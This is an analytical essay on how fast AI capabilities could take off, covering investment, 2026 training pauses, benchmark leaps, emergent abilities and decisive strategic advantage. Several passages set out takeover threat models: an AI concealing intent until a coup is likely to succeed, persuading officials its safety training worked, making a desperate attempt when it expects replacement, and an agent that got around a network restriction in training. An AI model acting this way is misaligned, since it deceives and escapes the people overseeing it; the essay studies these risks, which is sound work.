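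Large-scale investment has come sooner than Davidson assumed. In 2023 he estimated yearly investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of this, but not all, pays for AI data centres. The total is nearly 0.6% of world output.

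Early spending favours a slower takeoff. The more of the world's chips developers are already using for training when AI can do 20% of tasks, the less they can gain by suddenly using more. If these four companies' spending kept growing 77% a year, it would pass 5% of today's world output within four years, so the growth has to slow before long. Revenue also has to catch up, since the planned spending is more than five times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors lost patience and spending collapsed, the chips would remain, and developers with a new idea could apply it at once to cheap, idle hardware.

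### The pauses of 2026

Christiano assumes that if a capability is worth having, somebody will soon use it. In 2026 several developers chose instead to delay both training and releases.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got around a network restriction during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

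These pauses show that the largest developers will give up some speed when their own systems alarm them, but not yet that the industry leaves much capability unused. At the recent pace, a two-week pause means about half a point less progress on Epoch's index, and a rival can fill a gap that short. OpenAI had also launched another model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November. Christiano's argument requires only one capable competitor to keep going, and in September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model of its own.

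A pause that every leading developer joined would be different, because no leading competitor would keep advancing while the others stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Such a pause would create an overhang of computing power if companies kept buying chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power quadruples during a year's halt, so research resumes at twice its old pace. If the halt comes at the start of the takeoff and research stops completely, the takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's halt delays its end by only about five months.

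The people who paused would have gained a year to study their existing systems, which may be worth more to them than the five months. But capabilities would then rise faster, and the first laboratory to restart could gain more from each week's lead than before the pause.

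## Which measure of progress has to be continuous

The claim that AI progress is continuous means little until somebody names the measure that should rise without a break. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo as an example (Yudkowsky and Christiano). It was a small step in its technical ingredients, most of which earlier programs already had, but it broke the trend in Go-playing strength.

Christiano expected smooth progress because people would build and sell any weaker system worth having. The table shows how well this reasoning applies to four common measures of progress.

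| Measure | Example of progress | Does Christiano's reason make it smooth? |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth rises from 3% to 4% | Only if weaker systems spread through most industries quickly |
| Scores on tests | A model solves more puzzles | Hardly at all for one test, somewhat for a broad index |
| Value for money | A firm gets the same work done for less | Yes, if people want weaker systems and the law lets them use them |
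| Power against opposition | An actor gets its way although others resist | Partly for countries, doubtfully for one company or one AI |

### World output and the point of no return

Christiano used world output in his test because he thought it was a good indicator of other transformative effects, including large military advantages. If he was right, people could judge how close they were to an AI with overwhelming power by watching world output.

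Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that GDP growth could stay normal until it was too late. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each might require different abilities and take a different amount of time to follow. Suppose AI that can speed up the economy appears in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI that can take control of a government appears in 2033 and takes one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2034, two years before growth accelerates.

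Kokotajlo gave several reasons why power might come first. New AI abilities tend to be very expensive at the start. An AI that costs $1 million a day is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that for one very good strategist. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while power can be taken quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

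Kokotajlo thought an AI with bad goals would win if it could neutralise its opponents, since delay would then favour it, so it might not need to conquer anything. In 2020 those opponents were a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. The AI would only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected humans would presumably be saying this already.

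Other routes on Kokotajlo's list don't need an AI with goals of its own. Rival governments might hoard their best AI as if in a cold war, so that it never reaches the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve problems of safety and government. People might also cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, if the tools for it spread. Kokotajlo pointed out that dozens of actors could already cause one in 2020, while none could raise world growth noticeably, for example to 9% a year.

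He claimed only that the point of no return is loosely connected to output, not that it must come first. The events of 2026 give him some support. That year, OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, while the IMF expected ordinary growth of 3.1%. This was not a point of no return, but a dangerous ability did arrive before growth visibly accelerated.

Large differences between AIs can also have little effect on world output. When the work people still do is the bottleneck, an AI that speeds up its share of the work a thousandfold adds hardly more to output than one that speeds it up tenfold.

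### The dispute over 1700

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thought it was by then too late for anyone else to change who would dominate the world. But the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and he put the real rise in world growth at around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo inferred that the AI equivalent of the conquests could come before growth noticeably accelerated.

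A reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

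The reader then translated the story into modern terms. US output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then double again in seven. Strange things would happen during those seven years, but an observer would be sure that a new era had begun only at the end of them. The reader wouldn't have found this future surprising.

Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence for a gap between power and output than he had thought. He still held that an observer could first have noticed the change around 1700, and that the point of no return had passed by then. The remaining disagreement was less about the events than about how visible the early part of the curve would be. This matters for AI because an economy that doubles in seven years is growing by more than 10% a year, and people who wait for economists to confirm the trend may be waiting for most of the time they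 have.

Kokotajlo later discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products will take far less time to develop than past products, so firms will have months or years to use each one before a much better version exists. His argument supports a shorter economic delay, but it doesn't show that taking power would take longer than that delay.

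Matthew Barnett, another commenter, raised a problem with using output as the measure. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that steam engines, electric generators, lasers and computers required costly restructuring, and that the first effect of such a technology may be to lower output. In that case, output could fall just as a new kind of AI starts to matter. Someone else suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which reflect what investors expect. Kokotajlo thought this was a much better measure than world output, but still not a great one.

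### What people want to know about a takeoff

Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring. On this view, a takeoff is slower the more the run-up to the first point of no return includes small failures people can learn from, many different kinds of AI, widespread alarm, several projects of similar ability, and a world that is already strange. This definition is vaguer than Christiano's and much harder to apply, but Kokotajlo preferred it because he thought Christiano's defined the wrong thing.

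He described two imaginary futures in which the definitions disagree. In one, new AI takes several years to spread, so the economy still looks normal. During those years, people become alarmed about AI, see it fail in small ways and watch many projects compete. An AI then neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have reached most factories. Economic growth eventually jumps from 3% a year to 300%, without a period of 30% growth in between. This counts as fast under Christiano's test, although people had years of warning.

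In the other future, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI that nobody expected. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, so almost no business can afford it, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Costs then fall gradually, and world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This future passes Christiano's test even though the decisive event came almost without warning.

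Larsen makes a similar complaint in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calling the four-year criterion "obviously arbitrary". He thinks people attach other beliefs to the phrase "slow takeoff", such as that the world will have woken up or that making AI safe will be easier. He would rather discuss when particular milestones will happen. Dated milestones avoid this confusion, but they leave out how much will go visibly wrong before the last one, which is the question that made people care about takeoff speed.

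### A jump to AGI and a jump from it

People who agree to measure AI's abilities directly may still be talking about different periods. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished sudden emergence from an explosive aftermath. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* defines the first as an abrupt move from a series of mostly inconsequential systems to an extremely capable one. In an explosive aftermath, abilities rise very quickly once AGI exists. People often call either one a "hard takeoff".

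A sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath could each happen without the other. Christiano expects an explosive aftermath but not a sudden emergence, while Byrnes thinks both are likely. A developer might also find a missing idea and reach human level overnight, but the system might then improve slowly because it had already learned everything it could from people. The argument that AI will help to build better AI is mainly evidence for an explosive aftermath, and much weaker evidence that AI will be unimportant until the explosion starts.

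Whether fast progress breaks a trend depends on what counts as a break. Sammy Martin counted sudden jumps in the rate of improvement as well as in ability itself. If a score rises ten points a year until one January and a hundred points a year afterwards, the score never jumps, but its progress is discontinuous in Martin's sense because its growth rate changes abruptly. Hyperbolic growth may become just as steep, but its rate increases continuously.

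Martin thought the distinction mattered for safety research. Some researchers hope to use each AI to help supervise a slightly more capable one. This could work even if new systems arrived very quickly, as long as each was only a little better than the one before. It would probably fail if one system were far more capable than its supervisor. On this view, the gap in ability between successive systems needs to be small, regardless of what happens in the economy.

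One reader objected that continuity depends on how closely one looks. Every change is smooth at the scale of atoms, and the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous on the timescale of evolution. Martin agreed that "continuous" describes the world only loosely, but he thought it more useful for predictions, where it means that existing trends will carry on. Such a prediction therefore needs a timescale as well as a measure, because a measure that rises smoothly from year to year may still double within a month.

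### Why test scores leap

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test came out. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend, rising from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or so that Epoch estimates for recent years.

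AI Impacts would probably not count the ARC-AGI-3 result as a discontinuity, since the test had no earlier trend to break and the scores had only just risen above zero. The result was still a very abrupt change in what the best AI could do on that test.

An index can hide such leaps by averaging them. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and the best score on each goes from almost nothing to almost perfect within six months. If these leaps are spread evenly over ten years, the index rises by about ten points a year without any visible jump. Epoch's method is more elaborate but works similarly. It assumes that the chance of success on a test follows an S-shaped curve as a model's general ability passes the test's difficulty, so a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in any one score.

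This makes the index a better guide to general ability but a worse guide to any one danger. If one of the 40 tests measured skill at designing weapons, going from no skill to mastery would raise the index by only 2.5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also tested it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task, and it scored 99.9%. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare it with other models, because the software behind that result is the same for every company.

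Changing the software raised the score by 37 points, while the models' progress since March raised it by 62. If one treats the scores as success rates and compares the odds, the software made the larger difference. It raised the odds of success about 590-fold between the two results on the same day, while the models' progress raised them about 330-fold between March and September. Neither scale is obviously correct, so people can use the same three scores to describe AI progress as either sudden or gradual.

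### Emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small models. In one example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored almost nothing on a set of arithmetic problems, while the version with 13 billion did much better.

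Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in the large collection of tests they examined appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its performance improved smoothly with model size.

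The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model has an independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then shoots up. Which one matters depends on how the answer will be used. Wei argued that for many tasks people want exactly the right answer, and that a wrong sum is not much better if it is close. That would be true for a bank, but a programmer who can correct a wrong line might value a partly correct answer almost in proportion to how much of it is right. Christiano's argument depends on many uses being like the programmer's, because a smooth rise in partial credit earns nothing if customers pay only for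 perfect results.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

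Jumps may still be partly predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when models without that extra training would acquire the ability. They could do this for models using up to four times as much computing power. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, that gives about a year's notice. But researchers must know which task to test, so the method is less useful for an ability nobody has thought of.

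### Value for money

Christiano's argument fits best when progress is measured by value for money. The investors he describes need only a buyer who would rather pay for a weaker system than do without it. They don't care about test scores for their own sake, and they don't need the whole world economy to change.

Even here, competition makes a jump in level unlikely, but it doesn't keep the slope constant. Suppose a person does a job for $50, and an AI can do it equally well for $500 in computing costs, which fall tenfold every year. For the first year the job still costs $50, because the person is cheaper. By the end of the second year the AI does it for $5. The cost never jumps, but it abruptly goes from constant to falling tenfold a year. Martin would call this discontinuous.

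The economy contains many jobs, and AI will become cheaper than people at different times in each. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed test score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Suppose AI could already do every job, at costs ranging from the same as a person's to a thousand times as much. It would take about three years to become cheaper than people at every job if its costs fell 9-fold a year, and about one year if they fell 900-fold.

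These are prices for tests, which are usually easier than jobs, and real firms would take longer to switch. But on those assumptions, value for money would improve steadily in every job AI had taken over, and the world would still fail Christiano's test, which requires the takeover of work to last about four years. So smooth progress on the measure his argument supports best is not enough to establish his forecast about output.

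### Power against opposition

Christiano's argument that somebody will want a fairly strong weapon before an overwhelming one seems right for weapons such as missiles and drones, which governments buy in large numbers and use to deter one another. It is less convincing for an AI or a small group that hopes to take power by surprise, because carrying out only part of a coup is useless.

Suppose an AI would gain one unit of whatever it wants by taking power and lose ten if people caught it trying. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 91%. If that chance rises steadily by ten percentage points a year, people see no attempt for nine years and then see one that will probably succeed. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about concealment. He also noted that the attacks of 11 September 2001 needn't have followed a smaller attack a year earlier with a tenth of the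 effect on the news, and that even if they had, the world responded to the later attacks in a completely different way.

An AI might act earlier if it had less to lose. Kokotajlo mentions AIs that expect their developers to replace them, which could do worse by waiting than by making a desperate attempt. Less careful systems may also misjudge their chances. People would then see failed attempts, and the agent that got around a network restriction at OpenAI in September 2026 may be a very mild example. Whether AI power becomes visible gradually therefore depends on what AIs want and expect, and competition among their developers has little effect on that.

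### How a smooth curve can give a decisive lead

One project can gain a large advantage over another even if progress is continuous. If two projects follow the same smooth curve four months apart, the ratio between their abilities depends on how fast the curve is rising.

| Time for ability to double | Advantage if the lead stays at four months | Lead in time if the advantage stays at 1.26-fold |
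|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.26-fold | 4 months |
| Four months | 2-fold | 40 days |
| One month | 16-fold | 10 days |

In the middle column, the leader's advantage grows from 26% to 16-fold. The right-hand column shows the case where the speed-up helps the follower catch up.

Kokotajlo made the case for the middle column in August 2019, when he argued that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Christiano's view that takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the real Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, the necessary lead would shrink to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that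 size, and he thought one might keep its discoveries secret for long enough.

Commenters disputed how much a technological lead is worth in war. One thought that Germany's army of 1939 would have run out of fuel if it had been moved to 1910, because the world's industry could not yet have supplied it. The same commenter pointed out that most of the serious weapons in Afghanistan when the United States invaded dated from a war that ended in 1989. America had a lead of more than a decade and far greater wealth, but the invasion still ended in political defeat, so a 16-fold advantage in ability need not give a 16-fold advantage in getting other people to obey.

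Christiano objected that a project gains more by trading than by keeping its inventions to itself. A company that sells its inventions earns money to buy computers and other companies' technology, so one that sells nothing should fall behind in an economy that is growing very fast. Another commenter replied that companies can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. That weakens Christiano's argument against secrecy, but it also means the leader would be selling useful AI to the rest of the world, much as he expected.

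Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument, which none of the commenters had caught. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he admitted that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway. If each car accelerates under its own power, the one that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. This is the middle column of the table. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the distance between them hardly grows, and the second car takes less time to cover it as they speed up. For AI, the wind stands for progress that everyone can use, such as published research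 and AI tools on sale. If all the speed-up comes from this shared progress, the projects end up in the right-hand column, with the same modest advantage as before.

The calculation depends on where the acceleration comes from. A laboratory that speeds up its research with a private model is closer to the middle column, since its rivals get the same help only when they have built something similar. A laboratory whose rivals can buy nearly the same model is closer to the right-hand column. The lead on Epoch's index has changed often, which suggests that companies have shared most of the acceleration so far. Holding back the strongest systems, a practice that became more prominent in 2026, would move laboratories toward the middle column.

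The leader's size matters as much as its lead. A project with a thousandth of the world's resources that used them 16 times as well as everyone else could accomplish only about 1.6% of what the rest of the world could, far too little to dominate it. A country with a quarter of the world's resources and the same advantage could accomplish more than five times as much as everyone else combined. This fits Christiano's view. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

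By the end of his review, Kokotajlo thought a large lead was harder to keep than he had supposed, but he still considered a decisive advantage possible if, say, one company was doing 30% of the important research when the takeoff began. He imagined a company, probably already controlled by AIs it had built or bought, gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting the United States. For that route, the ratio between two laboratories' abilities matters less than whether officials can tell when an AI is misleading them.
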